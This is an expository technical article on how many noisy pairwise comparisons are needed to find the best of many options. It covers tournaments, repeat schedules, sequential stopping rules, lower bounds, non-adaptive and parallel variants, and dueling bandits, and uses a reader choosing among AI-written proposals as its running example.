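# How many noisy human comparisons it takes to find the best of many options

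## What it means to find the best option by comparing pairs

Choosing the best of several options by judging them two at a time is a standard problem in computer science and statistics, usually called maximum selection. If a person has 16 AI-written proposals for the same project and wants the best one, they can read two side by side, say which is better, and go on to other pairs until one proposal remains. Each judgement is a comparison, and k is the number of options, here 16. The problem is to work out how many comparisons the person needs when some of the judgements will be wrong.

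### Counting when nobody errs

Suppose first that the person always picks the better proposal. *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* (Acharya, Falahatgar and colleagues, 2018) describes the obvious method, which is to compare two options, keep the winner, and compare it with a new option until none are left. Every comparison removes one option, so 15 comparisons reduce 16 proposals to one. A knockout tournament, which pairs the options, drops the losers and pairs the winners again until one remains, also takes 15 comparisons (8 + 4 + 2 + 1).

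No method gets by with fewer. Lecture notes from Texas A&M University give a short proof. An option that has never lost might still be the best, so every option except the winner has to lose at least once. A comparison produces exactly one loser, and so k − 1 losers take k − 1 comparisons. (Reading every proposal once isn't enough. Eight comparisons would cover all 16 and leave eight of them unbeaten.)

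Wu (2026), in *Quantum ordinal optimization under a fixed comparison budget*, proved that with q error-free comparisons among k options, where q is less than k − 1, no procedure can guarantee finding the best option with probability above (q + 1)/k. Wu's companion paper, *Quantum ordinal selection with two comparisons* (2026), gives a one-paragraph argument. At most q + 1 options can be connected to each other through q comparisons. The answers give no information about how that connected group compares with the rest, so if the options are in random order, the group contains the best one with probability at most (q + 1)/k. With seven comparisons on 16 proposals, the highest chance a person can guarantee is therefore 50%, which they can reach by picking eight proposals at random and running a knockout among them.

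Sorting options takes more comparisons than finding the best one. There are k! possible orders of k options, and in the worst case each comparison rules out at most half of the orders that remain, so any sorting method needs at least log₂(k!) comparisons. Merge sort comes close to this minimum and, as Acharya and colleagues note, stays below k log₂ k. In the worst case, sorting 16 proposals takes at least 45 comparisons, while finding the best takes 15. For 1,024 proposals, the figures are roughly 8,770 and 1,023. Judging every possible pair would take 120 comparisons for 16 proposals and 523,776 for 1,024.

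### What a wrong answer does

Suppose the person sometimes makes mistakes. The error rate p is the probability that they pick the worse option in a single comparison. The margin Δ is the probability that they pick the better option, minus one half, so an error rate of 0.25 gives a margin of 0.25, and a coin flip has a margin of zero. The failure probability δ applies to the whole search rather than to a single comparison. It is the chance of ending up with a wrong option that the person is willing to accept.

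The natural remedy for noisy answers is to repeat the comparison and take the majority. *Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) starts from this idea. If each answer is wrong with probability p = 0.25, a majority of three is wrong 15.6% of the time (about 1.6% when all three answers are wrong and 14.1% when exactly two are). With five answers, the error falls to 10.4%. The first two extra answers therefore reduce the error by about 9 percentage points, and the next two by only about 5. You can save one question by skipping the third whenever the first two answers agree, which happens 62.5% of the time at this error rate. Taking the majority reduces the error only if p is below one half.

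Without any repeats, a knockout is fragile. The best of 16 proposals has to win four matches in a row, and with p = 0.25 it does so with probability 0.75⁴, about 32%. Among 1,024 proposals it has to win ten, and the chance drops to about 6%. The fragility comes entirely from the few matches that involve the best option. In a bracket of 16, the other 11 matches could all go the wrong way without costing the best proposal its title. But a single loss is final. Giving every match the same number of repeats, decided by majority, has the following effect:

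| Answers per match | Error per match | Best of 16 wins | Comparisons | Best of 1,024 wins | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 32% | 15 | 6% | 1,023 |
| 3 | 15.6% | 51% | 45 | 18% | 3,069 |
| 5 | 10.4% | 65% | 75 | 34% | 5,115 |
| 9 | 4.9% | 82% | 135 | 61% | 9,207 |

Repeating every comparison the same number of times uses more comparisons than necessary. Feige and colleagues showed that varying the number of repeats can keep the total proportional to k for any fixed p below one half and any fixed δ.

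The choice of format also matters once the person makes errors. With perfect judgement, it makes no difference whether they run a bracket or keep a reigning champion and send in challengers one by one. With p = 0.25 and a random order of entry, the best of 16 proposals wins the champion format only about 19% of the time, because it has to win up to 15 matches if it enters early. Drawing two of the remaining proposals at random for each match raises this to about 28%, compared with 32% for the bracket. *Random Knockout Tournaments* (2016) conjectures, without proving it, that of all the formats it considers, the balanced bracket gives the strongest player the best chance of winning and one match per round gives the worst. In *Scaling in Tournaments*, Ben-Naim, Redner and Vazquez found a difference in the same direction for large fields, which they attributed to weak players lasting a long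 time in one-match-at-a-time tournaments by not being drawn.

A knockout is an adaptive procedure, meaning that later pairs depend on earlier answers. The second-round pairs can't be known until the first round is over. Comparing all 120 pairs from a list drawn up in advance is not adaptive.

### Best, nearly best, or ranked

How much a 68% chance of missing the best of 16 proposals matters depends on what wins instead. Ben-Naim and colleagues worked this out round by round for a very large field. Let F be the chance that the winner of a bracket comes from some top group. The winner of a bracket twice as large comes from that group if the winners of both halves do, or if only one does and it wins the last match, which gives F² + 2F(1 − F)(1 − p). The same reasoning for 16 proposals, with p = 0.25 and each match judged once, puts the winner among the best two about 52% of the time and among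 the best four about 75% of the time. The worst proposal has a 1 in 256 chance of winning. *Randomness in Competitions* (Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues, 2012) calls such tournaments "efficient but unfair", which is about right, though unfairness to the proposals may not matter much to the person choosing one.

So we have to settle the goal before counting comparisons. Finding the exact best means identifying the single top option with probability at least 1 − δ. All the percentages in the table refer to this goal. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, point out that when two options are almost tied, establishing which is better may take many questions even though it would make little difference which one is chosen.

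Work such as *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues, 2017) defines an ε-best option as one that the true best beats with probability at most one half plus ε. If ε is 0.05, a person comparing the chosen proposal with the true best would prefer the true best at most 55% of the time. This definition treats options as near when they are hard to tell apart, but one can also define nearness by rank, as Wu does. Under either definition, a near-best option is easier to find than the best. For example, seven error-free comparisons find the best of eight options picked at random from 16. That option is the best of all 16 with probability 50%, but it is one of the top three with probability 90%, because the eight picks miss all three only one time in ten. The two definitions can give different results, since the third-best proposal may be clearly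 worse than the first, and in a strong field the tenth may be almost indistinguishable from the first.

A knockout doesn't produce a full ranking, or even reliably identify the second-best option. That option may have met the winner in the first round, and in a random bracket of 16 it reaches the final only 8 times in 15, even with perfect judgement. Klappenecker explains how to find it in *Finding the Second Largest Element*. Only an option that lost to the winner can be second, so there are four candidates, and three more comparisons find the best of them. With the 15 comparisons in the knockout, that makes 18, and Klappenecker proves that no method can guarantee fewer.

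A research facility that divides instrument time among many applicants does need a full ranking, because it has more than one winner to pick. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) argues that judging every pair of proposals is a better basis for this than scoring each one separately, but concedes that the quadratic workload is impractical for human experts and uses a language model to make the comparisons. Someone who wants only the best proposal would spend most of that work ordering the others, and still couldn't be certain of finding it. Ben-Naim and colleagues estimate that in a round-robin of k options, where every pair meets a fixed number of times, roughly the top √k have a realistic chance of finishing first, or about 32 of 1,024. Their estimate ignores constant factors, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful.

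### What the simple account takes for granted

The percentages above depend on three simplifying assumptions. First, the options have a true order of quality, so every pair has a worse option. Second, errors in different answers are independent. Third, every pair is equally hard to judge, so p is the same for a brilliant proposal against a hopeless one as for two that differ by a sentence.

Equal difficulty is the easiest of these assumptions to relax, up to a point. Feige and colleagues only require each answer to be right with at least some fixed probability above one half, so their guarantees still hold when some pairs are easier. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) adopts the same model for a different problem and states that this minimum applies to every query, including repeats of the same pair and pairs whose values are arbitrarily close. The minimum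 is hard to believe for a human reader judging very close pairs, because the choice presumably approaches a coin flip as two proposals approach equal quality.

Ben-Naim and colleagues call the fixed upset probability "a very significant assumption", and their basketball data don't fit it perfectly. In the US college championship, the underdog won about 27.5% of the 1,680 games played from 1979 to 2006. But to reproduce which teams won their groups of 16, they had to set the upset probability at 17.5% in the bracket formula in their earlier paper. Part of the gap comes from the seeding, which keeps strong teams apart in the early rounds, and simulating the real schedule raised the fitted value to 22%. The rest would be expected if the strongest teams faced easier matches than the average team did, though the data set is small and other explanations are possible. The 32% is too pessimistic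 if the best proposal is likewise much better than most of the others, but it could be too generous if the best proposal has several close rivals.

The assumption that answers are independent is more doubtful when they all come from one person. Luck can change when two basketball teams play again, but a reader who compares the same two proposals again may well be misled by the same thing, such as a confident tone or a flaw in the budget that is easy to miss. The drop in the error rate from 25% to 15.6% with three answers assumes that each answer is independent of the others.

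## How many comparisons are needed when every answer has the same chance of error

The simplest model, which Feige and colleagues set out in 1994, assumes that the options have a true order of quality, that errors are independent, and that every pair is equally hard to judge. The procedure may choose each comparison based on earlier answers, and repeated judgements of the same pair are as independent as judgements of different pairs.

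Much of the theory gives only the rate at which the number of comparisons grows with k. A procedure takes "of order k log k" comparisons if the count stays within a constant factor of k log k as k grows, where the constant may depend on p. Feige and colleagues found the growth rate for the maximum in 1994, but an exact constant was not known until 2023.

### The same number of answers for every match

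The direct approach is to take a procedure that works for an error-free judge and repeat each comparison until the majority is almost certainly right. A knockout has k − 1 matches. If each majority is wrong with probability at most δ/k, the chance that any is wrong is below δ, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority of n answers is wrong with probability at most exp(−2nΔ²). So n = ln(k/δ)/(2Δ²) answers per match are enough, and the total is of order k log(k/δ).

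*Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* still uses this argument for its noisy case, and proves a condition that is easy to overlook. The error-free procedure must have a limit on its number of comparisons that holds even when some replies are wrong, because the sum includes every comparison. A knockout meets this condition because it ends after k − 1 matches, whoever wins.

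With p = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, an exact calculation gives 27 answers per match for 16 proposals (405 comparisons in total) and 53 for 1,024 proposals (54,219 in total). The number of answers per match roughly doubles while the number of proposals grows 64-fold, because answers per match grow with log k.

These counts are higher than necessary because they are set so that every match is reliable, when only the best option's own log₂ k matches need to be. With that weaker requirement, 17 answers per match are enough for 16 proposals (255 comparisons) and 23 are enough for 1,024 (23,529 comparisons). The number of answers per match still grows with k, but only as the logarithm of log k.

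### More answers for later matches

To stop this growth, Feige and colleagues used more answers per match in later rounds. Their schedule gives each match one answer in the first round, three in the second, and two more in each round after that. Half of the matches in a knockout take place in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so on, so the extra answers in late rounds add little to the total.

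For 16 proposals, the schedule takes 8 × 1 + 4 × 3 + 2 × 5 + 1 × 7 = 37 comparisons. With p = 0.25, the best proposal wins its four matches with probabilities 0.750, 0.844, 0.896 and 0.929, so it wins the tournament with probability 0.527. With five times as many answers in every match (5, 15, 25 and 35), the total is 185 comparisons. The four probabilities rise to 0.896, 0.983, 0.997 and 0.999, and the best proposal wins the tournament with probability 0.877.

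The advantage of the rising schedule is clearest in a large field:

| Answers per match, by round | Comparisons, k = 16 | Best wins | Comparisons, k = 1,024 | Best wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in every round | 45 | 51% | 3,069 | 18% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 37 | 53% | 3,049 | 45% |
| 13 in every round | 195 | 91% | 13,299 | 78% |
| 5, 15, 25, 35, … | 185 | 88% | 15,245 | 88% |

Round i has k/2ⁱ matches with 2i − 1 answers each, so the total is less than 3k answers however many rounds there are. The best option's chance of losing a match shrinks by a roughly constant factor from one round to the next, so its chances of losing across all rounds also have a finite sum. With p = 0.25, the 1, 3, 5 schedule gives the best option at least a 44% chance of winning in a field of any size.

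The chance of finding the best option can't exceed 75%, though, because a single answer decides that option's first-round match. Feige and colleagues therefore multiply the number of answers in every round by a factor of order log(1/δ), which reduces the failure probability to δ. The total number of comparisons is then of order k log(1/δ), with no log k factor.

For 16 proposals, the fivefold schedule uses its 185 comparisons inefficiently. Five answers per match leave the best proposal a 10% chance of losing in the first round, while 35 answers make the final safer than it needs to be. Giving 9, 13, 19 and 23 answers per match also takes 185 comparisons and finds the best about 91.5% of the time. The multiples of 1, 3, 5 make the proof short but aren't required in practice. Raising the number of answers by some fixed amount each round is enough to remove the log k.

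### Stopping once one option is far enough ahead

Deciding in advance to collect 17 answers is wasteful if the first eight all agree. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, give a full proof for a better rule that had long been folklore. The rule starts with even odds that the first option is better, updates the odds after each answer, and stops when they favor one option strongly enough. When every answer has the same chance p of error, the odds depend only on how many more answers favor one option than the other. A lead of L answers gives odds of ((1 − p)/p)^L to one, so with p = 0.25, leads of one, two, three and four give odds of 3, 9, 27 and 81 to one.

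If each answer is wrong with probability p = 1/4 and a person stops once one option leads by four answers, they choose the worse option one time in 82, or 1.2%. Each answer moves the lead towards the better option by 1 − 2p on average, so reaching a lead of L takes about L/(1 − 2p) answers. For a lead of four, the exact average is 7.8. Taking the majority of a fixed number of answers requires 17 answers to be as reliable. A bracket of 16 in which every match runs to a lead of four finds the best proposal 95.2% of the time and takes 117 comparisons on average, compared with 255 when every match uses 17 answers.

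The drawback is that the person doesn't know in advance how long the session will last. The number of comparisons has a standard deviation of about 17, so some sessions will go well past 140. The rule also requires knowing the error rate p. If the true error rate were 0.4 instead of 0.25, stopping at a lead of four would find the best of 16 only 49% of the time, after about 201 comparisons.

### Why sorting keeps the log k

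Feige and colleagues showed that sorting takes of order k log(k/δ) comparisons in the same model. Even an error-free judge needs about k log₂ k comparisons to sort, so noise raises the count by only a constant factor if δ is fixed, and no schedule of repeats can reduce the count to a constant multiple of k.

A ranking is correct only if every neighbouring pair is in the right order. Comparing two neighbours with a third option doesn't show which of them is higher, because the answers have the same chances either way. So people have to compare each neighbouring pair directly, and often enough to get all k − 1 pairs right. This requires a chance of error of about 1/k per pair, which takes of order log k answers for each. A knockout only has to find the best option, so it can put two mediocre options in the wrong order without affecting the result.

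Gu and Xu found the exact constant. As k grows, sorting with a vanishing failure probability takes

[1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p))] × k log₂ k

comparisons, where I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the amount of information in one noisy answer, measured in bits. The first term is the cost of learning the order at all: there are about k log₂ k bits to learn, and each answer supplies at most I(p) of them. The second term is the cost of checking the neighbours, and a person would have to pay it even to confirm a ranking that someone handed to them.

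The two numbers of comparisons must be added together, which isn't obvious, since one comparison might serve both purposes. To prove this, Gu and Xu divided the true order into groups of about log k neighbours and considered an easier problem, in which comparing two options from the same group reveals, without error, only that they share a group. Even then, a procedure needs about k log₂ k/I(p) comparisons between options in different groups. The neighbour checks all compare options within the same group, so they are additional.

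The constant is 2.28 for p = 0.1, 6.56 for p = 0.25 and about 43 for p = 0.4. For p = 0.1, the best earlier results had placed it between 1.88 and 6.21. Sorting 1,024 proposals at p = 0.25 would therefore take about 67,000 comparisons, ignoring lower-order terms that may not be small at this size.

When the goal is to find the option at a particular rank, the log factor depends on that rank. Feige and colleagues showed that finding the j-th best option, for j up to k/2, takes of order k log(j/δ) comparisons. Braverman, Mao and Weinberg (2016), in *Parallel Algorithms for Select and Partition with Noisy Comparisons*, proved that finding the median takes of order k log k/(1 − 2p)² comparisons even if a one-in-three chance of failure is acceptable, whereas of order k/(1 − 2p)² is enough for the best or worst option. They call the difference surprising because most known lower limits for the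 median came from the problem of finding the best or worst option. With fewer comparisons, a constant fraction of the options can't be reliably placed above or below the median, and the number above it is too uncertain to identify the middle one.

### A lower limit for every procedure

A multiple of k log(1/δ) comparisons is enough to find the maximum. In *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved the minimum number of comparisons any procedure must use. Their proof compares two possible true orders.

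Moving any option that isn't the best to the top of the true order, while keeping the others in the same sequence, gives a second order with a different best option. A procedure that rarely fails must be able to tell the two orders apart. Only comparisons between the moved option and the options that originally ranked above it have different chances in the two orders. The moved option loses each of these comparisons with probability 1 − p in the first order and wins it with probability 1 − p in the second.

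Each of these comparisons provides only so much evidence. An answer multiplies the odds between the two orders by (1 − p)/p, in the right direction with probability 1 − p and in the wrong direction with probability p. On average, the logarithm of the odds moves the right way by

D = (1 − 2p) ln((1 − p)/p),

which statisticians call the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two answer distributions. With p = 0.25 it is 0.549. After an average of n such comparisons, a standard inequality puts the failure probability in at least one of the two orders at ¼ exp(−nD) or more.

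It remains to choose which option to move. Every comparison involves one option that ranks lower than the other, so we can charge the comparison to that option. If the procedure makes m comparisons on average, the charges are spread over the k − 1 options below the best, and at least one of them has been charged no more than m/(k − 1) times. Moving that option to the top gives δ ≥ ¼ exp(−mD/(k − 1)), or

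m ≥ (k − 1) ln(1/(4δ))/D.

When answers can be wrong, losing once is not enough to rule an option out, so every option except the winner has to lose often enough that error is an unlikely explanation. For 16 proposals with p = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, this takes at least 44 comparisons.

### The sharp count

Zhu and colleagues also gave a procedure that comes as close to the limit as possible when δ is small. The number of comparisons needed, on average and for the least favourable order, is

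k ln(1/δ) / [(1 − 2p) ln((1 − p)/p)],

up to a factor that tends to one as δ goes to zero.

Their procedure puts each option into a random sample with probability 1/ln k and finds the best of the sample with a tournament. It then compares every other option with the sample winner, stopping once one of the two has a sufficient lead, and discards those that lose. A second tournament among the remaining options picks the result. Nearly all of the comparisons are in the middle step. Each option there can be tested with an error probability of δ rather than δ/k, because the only fatal mistake is discarding the true best. Keeping a few poor options by mistake only adds entrants to the last tournament.

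The table gives the number of comparisons per option for δ = 0.05. The fourth column gives the number for an actual bracket of 16 in which every match runs to the smallest lead (two, four or eleven) that makes the best proposal win at least 95% of the time. The last column keeps the log k factor, because each of 1,023 matches must be reliable enough that all of them are probably right.

| Error rate p | Proven lower limit | Sharp formula | Bracket of 16 | 1,024 options, every match right |
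|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| 0.25 | 2.9 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 18 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 37 | 50 | 122 |

The error rate matters far more than the failure probability. Going from p = 0.25 to p = 0.4 multiplies the count by almost seven. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies the formula by only about 1.5. For p near one half, D is close to 8Δ², so halving the margin makes the count four times as large. (All of this assumes that every pair has the same margin, which real proposals won't.)

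The formula is exact only as δ approaches zero, and 0.05 isn't very close to zero. The proven lower bound has ln(1/(4δ)) where the formula has ln(1/δ). At a 5% failure probability (δ = 0.05), those are 1.6 and 3.0, so the true minimum could be some way below the formula, and the theory doesn't determine how far. At one in a million they are 12.4 and 13.8, and the difference hardly matters.

The formula can also give a count too low to be possible. For p = 0.01 it gives 0.67 comparisons per option, but even an error-free judge needs nearly one, because every option except the winner has to lose at least once. Zhu and colleagues also discuss this case, in which p is tiny compared with δ and the count is about k because almost every answer is right the first time.

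At realistic sizes, the known procedures need more comparisons than the formula gives. The sample-and-filter procedure can fail at three points, so it guarantees only that the overall chance of error is at most 3δ, and keeping that to 5% means setting δ to about 1.7%. For 1,024 proposals with p = 0.25, this takes roughly 8,000 to 9,000 comparisons, against 5,600 from the formula. An ordinary bracket whose required lead rises from round to round (3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and so on) does about as well, with a 95% chance of success after 8,400 comparisons on average. It therefore seems sensible to add a third to a half to the formula's figures when planning.

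These are all average counts. A person with a hard cap on the number of comparisons can't always wait for a clear lead. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing*, showed that the growth rate is the same with a cap unless p and δ both go to zero together, but left the exact count for that setting open.

Later work hasn't changed the count for finding the best option by comparing pairs. Gu, Li and Xu (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold*, found the exact constant for a related task, deciding whether at least j of k noisy yes/no values are "yes". For j = 1 it agrees with the formula above. They list the exact constant for finding the j-th best option by comparisons as an open problem. Gu, Li and Xu (2026), in *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions*, proved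 a general lower limit for yes/no functions of noisy bits, which recovers the log factor for many problems. The problem they cover that is closest to finding the maximum is deciding whether any of k bits is a one, and its count remains proportional to k.

### Fixing the pairs in advance

Everything above relies on using earlier answers to choose later pairs. If someone has to write the full list of pairs, including repeats, before seeing any answers, the number of comparisons needed grows with k² instead of k.

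This is because the list has to include the comparison between the best option and the second best, and nobody knows beforehand which two those are. Swapping the top two options changes the probabilities of the results only in direct comparisons between them. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so at least one pair gets no more than an equal share of the list, and that pair might be the top two. By the two-order argument, the list therefore needs at least ln(1/(4δ))/D comparisons for every possible pair, as Zhu and colleagues showed. With p = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, that is 352 comparisons for 16 proposals and about 1.5 million for 1,024, compared with 117 and 8,400 for the adaptive brackets.

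Judging every pair of order log k times is enough, but the extra log k is unnecessary. *Sorted Top-k in Rounds* (Braverman, Mao and Peres, 2019) had already given a fixed list of order k² log(1/δ) comparisons, although Zhu and colleagues later left the question open. The results on the list are used to play out a knockout tournament. In a field of 16, the final could be between any of 64 pairs, while each first-round match is a single known pair. It is therefore more efficient to repeat the possible finals least and the first-round pairs most.

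With 16 proposals, there are 8 first-round pairs, 16 possible pairs for the second round, 32 for the third and 64 for the final. Collecting 7, 5, 3 and 1 answers per pair in those rounds makes a list of 56 + 80 + 96 + 64 = 296 comparisons. The best proposal wins with probability 52.7%, the same as in the 37-comparison tournament, because its chances of winning the four matches are the same numbers in reverse order. Using the answers that this reading ignores could avoid some of the extra comparisons, but the lower limit shows that most of them are unavoidable.

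### How many rounds a parallel version takes

Some procedures work in a few rounds, which makes them more adaptive than a fixed list of comparisons but less than fully adaptive. All the comparisons in a round happen at once, and their results can affect only later rounds. This suits a group of judges. Braverman and colleagues give the example of peer grading, where each round might take a week.

Adding a second round provides most of the saving. Suppose error-free judges have 1,024 proposals. Comparing all pairs at once takes 523,776 comparisons. If the judges split the proposals into 64 groups of 16, compare all pairs within each group, and then compare all pairs of group winners, they need 7,680 + 2,016 = 9,696. In general, two rounds take of order k^(4/3) comparisons for k proposals, and Braverman, Mao and Peres proved that this remains true with noisy answers. With three rounds, the count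 is proportional to k, apart from powers of log k.

A stricter version of the problem treats the options as teams that can each play at most one game a day. The 1, 3, 5 schedule then lasts 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 days for 16 teams and 100 days for 1,024, the square of the number of knockout rounds. Feige and colleagues found a tournament that takes on the order of log(k/δ) days while keeping the total number of games on the order of k log(1/δ), and proved that no fixed set of tournament rules can improve on either growth rate.

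Their faster tournament places the options on the nodes of a binary tree and runs many small contests at the same time, each between the option at a node and the two options just below it. The winner takes the upper place. The best option sometimes loses and drops back, but on average it climbs, and a counter at the top keeps a few bad results from dislodging it. To save comparisons, they remove the bottom levels of the tree during the tournament, once the best option has most likely left them.

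Using fewer rounds doesn't help one person judging alone. They read one pair at a time and know each answer before choosing the next pair, so a fully adaptive procedure takes them no extra time.

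## Why options of nearly equal quality dominate the cost

Some pairs of proposals are much harder to judge than others, so from here on Δ is the margin for a particular pair. Feige and colleagues allow for this in their count only by assuming that every match needs as many comparisons as the hardest pair. Among 100 proposals, some pair is almost certainly very hard to judge.

### Separating one pair

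Suppose a person judges the same pair n times and picks the better option with probability 1/2 + Δ each time. The better option wins n/2 + nΔ times on average, and chance typically shifts this total by about √n/2 in either direction. The majority becomes reliable once nΔ is a few times larger than √n/2, so n must be some multiple of 1/Δ². By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(1/δ)/(2Δ²) answers are enough to keep the chance of a wrong majority at or below δ.

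No cleverer rule avoids the square, because Zhu and colleagues' lower limit also grows with 1/Δ² when margins are small.

The table uses δ = 0.05. Its last column shows the average for a person who stops at a lead of 3, 8 or 37 answers.

| Margin Δ | Better option wins | Enough by Hoeffding | Smallest fixed number | Average, stopping at a lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 24 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 60% | 150 | 67 | 37 |
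| 0.02 | 52% | 3,745 | about 1,690 | 834 |

Whichever method the person uses, going from a margin of 0.10 to 0.02 multiplies the work by more than 20.

The right lead depends on the margin, which the person usually doesn't know. Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, use a rule that doesn't require it. After t answers, they draw an interval of √(ln(1/δ)/t) on either side of the observed share of wins, and they stop when 1/2 falls outside the interval. The match is almost certainly over by the time the half-width shrinks to Δ/2, which takes 4 ln(1/δ)/Δ² answers, the same formula as before with a larger constant.

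Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier proved in *Identification of the Generalized Condorcet Winner in Multi-dueling Bandits* that when the margin Δ is unknown, the number of comparisons must grow slightly faster than 1/Δ², by a factor of order ln ln(1/Δ). The value of ln ln(1/Δ) rises only from about 1.4 at a margin of 0.02 to about 2.1 at a margin of 0.0002.

### Dueling bandits and their two goals

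Yue and colleagues were thinking of a search engine that a company installs on its internal network. The engine comes with k ways of ranking results and has to learn which one suits this company. It can mix the results of two rankings on one page and treat the user's clicks as a vote for one of them. They named this kind of problem dueling bandits: each step compares two options and returns only a noisy winner. (A "bandit" is a slot machine, the standard picture for an option whose payoff one learns by trying it.)

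Every comparison in this setting reaches a real user, who may get poor results. Yue and colleagues therefore measure regret, which is the sum, over all comparisons, of the margins by which the best option would beat each of the two options shown. A milder version counts only the margin over the better of the two. *Beat the Mean Bandit* (Yue and Joachims, 2011) notes that the regret of a comparison depends on which pair it involves, whereas every comparison counts equally when the goal is to identify the best option.

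As the margin between the best option and a rival shrinks, the number of comparisons needed to separate them grows much faster than the regret. By the Hoeffding figures, separating them takes 24 comparisons at a margin of 0.25 and 3,745 at a margin of 0.02, which is 156 times as many. The regret rises only by a factor of 12.5, from 24 × 0.25 = 6 to 3,745 × 0.02 = 75. One factor of the margin, Δ, cancels because showing someone a nearly best option does little harm. Accordingly, Yue and colleagues found that the lowest achievable regret over T comparisons is of order k log(T)/Δ in the worst case, where Δ is the margin between the best option and the runner-up.

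A tournament that is good at finding the best option can still have very high regret. Yue and colleagues give the example of a contest among three poor options that are almost indistinguishable, although the best option would beat any of them nearly every time. Settling that contest takes a huge number of comparisons, and each one adds close to the maximum regret. Their method compares a champion with all the remaining rivals in rotation. As soon as one rival clearly beats the champion, that rival takes over and the old champion's unfinished matches end. The method therefore doesn't have to settle a near tie between two mediocre options.

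A person choosing among proposals loses only time by reading two bad ones. The appropriate goal is therefore to identify the best proposal, and the number of comparisons is the right measure of effort.

### Adding up the rivals

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option more often than not. If there is one, the count for identifying it is of order

ln(1/δ) × (1/Δ₂² + 1/Δ₃² + … + 1/Δₖ²),

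where Δᵢ is the margin by which the winner beats rival i. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, credit a 2024 procedure by Maiti and colleagues with reaching this count, and their own procedure never exceeds it by more than logarithmic factors. The sum has one term for each rival and none for pairs of rivals, so two mediocre proposals can be as close to each other as they like.

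A procedure from Ren, Liu and Shroff (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, shows where the terms come from. It works in rounds, with a threshold that starts at one half and halves each time. Each round finds an option close to the best, compares all the remaining options with it, and discards those that the best would beat by more than the threshold. A rival with margin Δᵢ stays in until the threshold has fallen to roughly Δᵢ. Each round takes about four times as many answers per option as the one before, so most of the answers needed for a rival come from its last round, and the total is of order ln(1/δ)/Δᵢ², apart from the small ln ln term.

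Whether anything cheaper is possible depends on how the margins fit together. To rule out a rival, a procedure has to establish that some option beats it, and the cheapest evidence is the rival's heaviest defeat. Haddenhorst and colleagues turned this into a lower limit, also a sum over rivals. In the form that Saad and colleagues give for margins up to 0.25, the average count is at least

¼ ln(1/(4δ)) × (the sum of 1/Δ² over the rivals' heaviest defeats).

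The two sums match, up to constants, if every rival loses most heavily to the best option. Strong stochastic transitivity ensures this. Under this condition, the options have an order of quality, and an option beats a much worse rival at least as reliably as a slightly worse one. An order alone isn't enough, because the third-best option could lose narrowly to the best and heavily to the second best. Comparing it with the second best would then eliminate it with fewer comparisons. Saad and colleagues work out how many comparisons such shortcuts save, including when preferences form no consistent order.

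The lower limit covers only procedures that must also succeed without strong stochastic transitivity, so a procedure that assumes it can sometimes need fewer comparisons. Ren and colleagues cite a three-option case in which the number grows with 1/Δ rather than 1/Δ². Such a case arises if the best option beats the runner-up 52% of the time, and a weak third option never beats the best but beats the runner-up one time in 50. A few hundred comparisons with the third option will show that one of the leaders sometimes loses to it and the other doesn't. Transitivity then implies that the one that doesn't lose is better, so the 1,690 or so direct comparisons aren't needed. This method relies on almost certain outcomes, which human judgements of proposals probably seldom provide.

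Existing procedures use far more comparisons than the formula gives. Haddenhorst and colleagues ran theirs on randomly generated preferences with δ = 0.05. With five options and no margin below 0.10, it took 6,010 comparisons on average, whereas the formula gives at most 1,200. When margins could be as small as 0.025, it took 31,454, about five times as many. The smallest margin alone would lead us to expect a sixteenfold increase, but presumably few of the random pairs had margins near the minimum. The procedure found the right option in every run, so it was more conservative than a 5% failure probability requires.

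### When quality follows a bell curve

Calculating the sum for a whole field of proposals requires a model of the margins. In Thurstone's model, each option has a true quality. In every comparison, the judge perceives each of the two qualities with a separate, normally distributed error and picks the option that looks better. If the errors have standard deviation σ and the two options are a distance d apart, the better one wins with probability Φ(d/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, and Ren and colleagues proved a lower limit of the same 1/Δ² form for this model.

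Suppose quality is also normally distributed, and that quality and the judge's noise both have a standard deviation of 1. In the table, each option has the quality expected for its rank among 10 or 100 options.

| | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best option's quality above the average | 1.54 | 2.51 |
| Distance from best to runner-up | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Best beats runner-up | 65% | 60% |
| Runner-up's term, 1/Δ² | 46 | 99 |
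| Sum of 1/Δ² over all rivals | 111 | 716 |

As the number of options grows, the best option gets better, but the runner-up also gets closer to it. This happens because the normal curve falls so steeply at the top that adding options raises the runner-up's quality more than the best option's. At k = 1,000, the distance between them is about 0.29, and the best beats the runner-up 58% of the time. If quality instead followed an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail, the expected distance between the top two would be the same for every k.

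Ren and colleagues' elimination rounds would quickly narrow this field of 100. Once the threshold reaches one quarter, at most five rivals to the best option can remain. At one eighth, only the runner-up can remain, and the round at one sixteenth eliminates it too.

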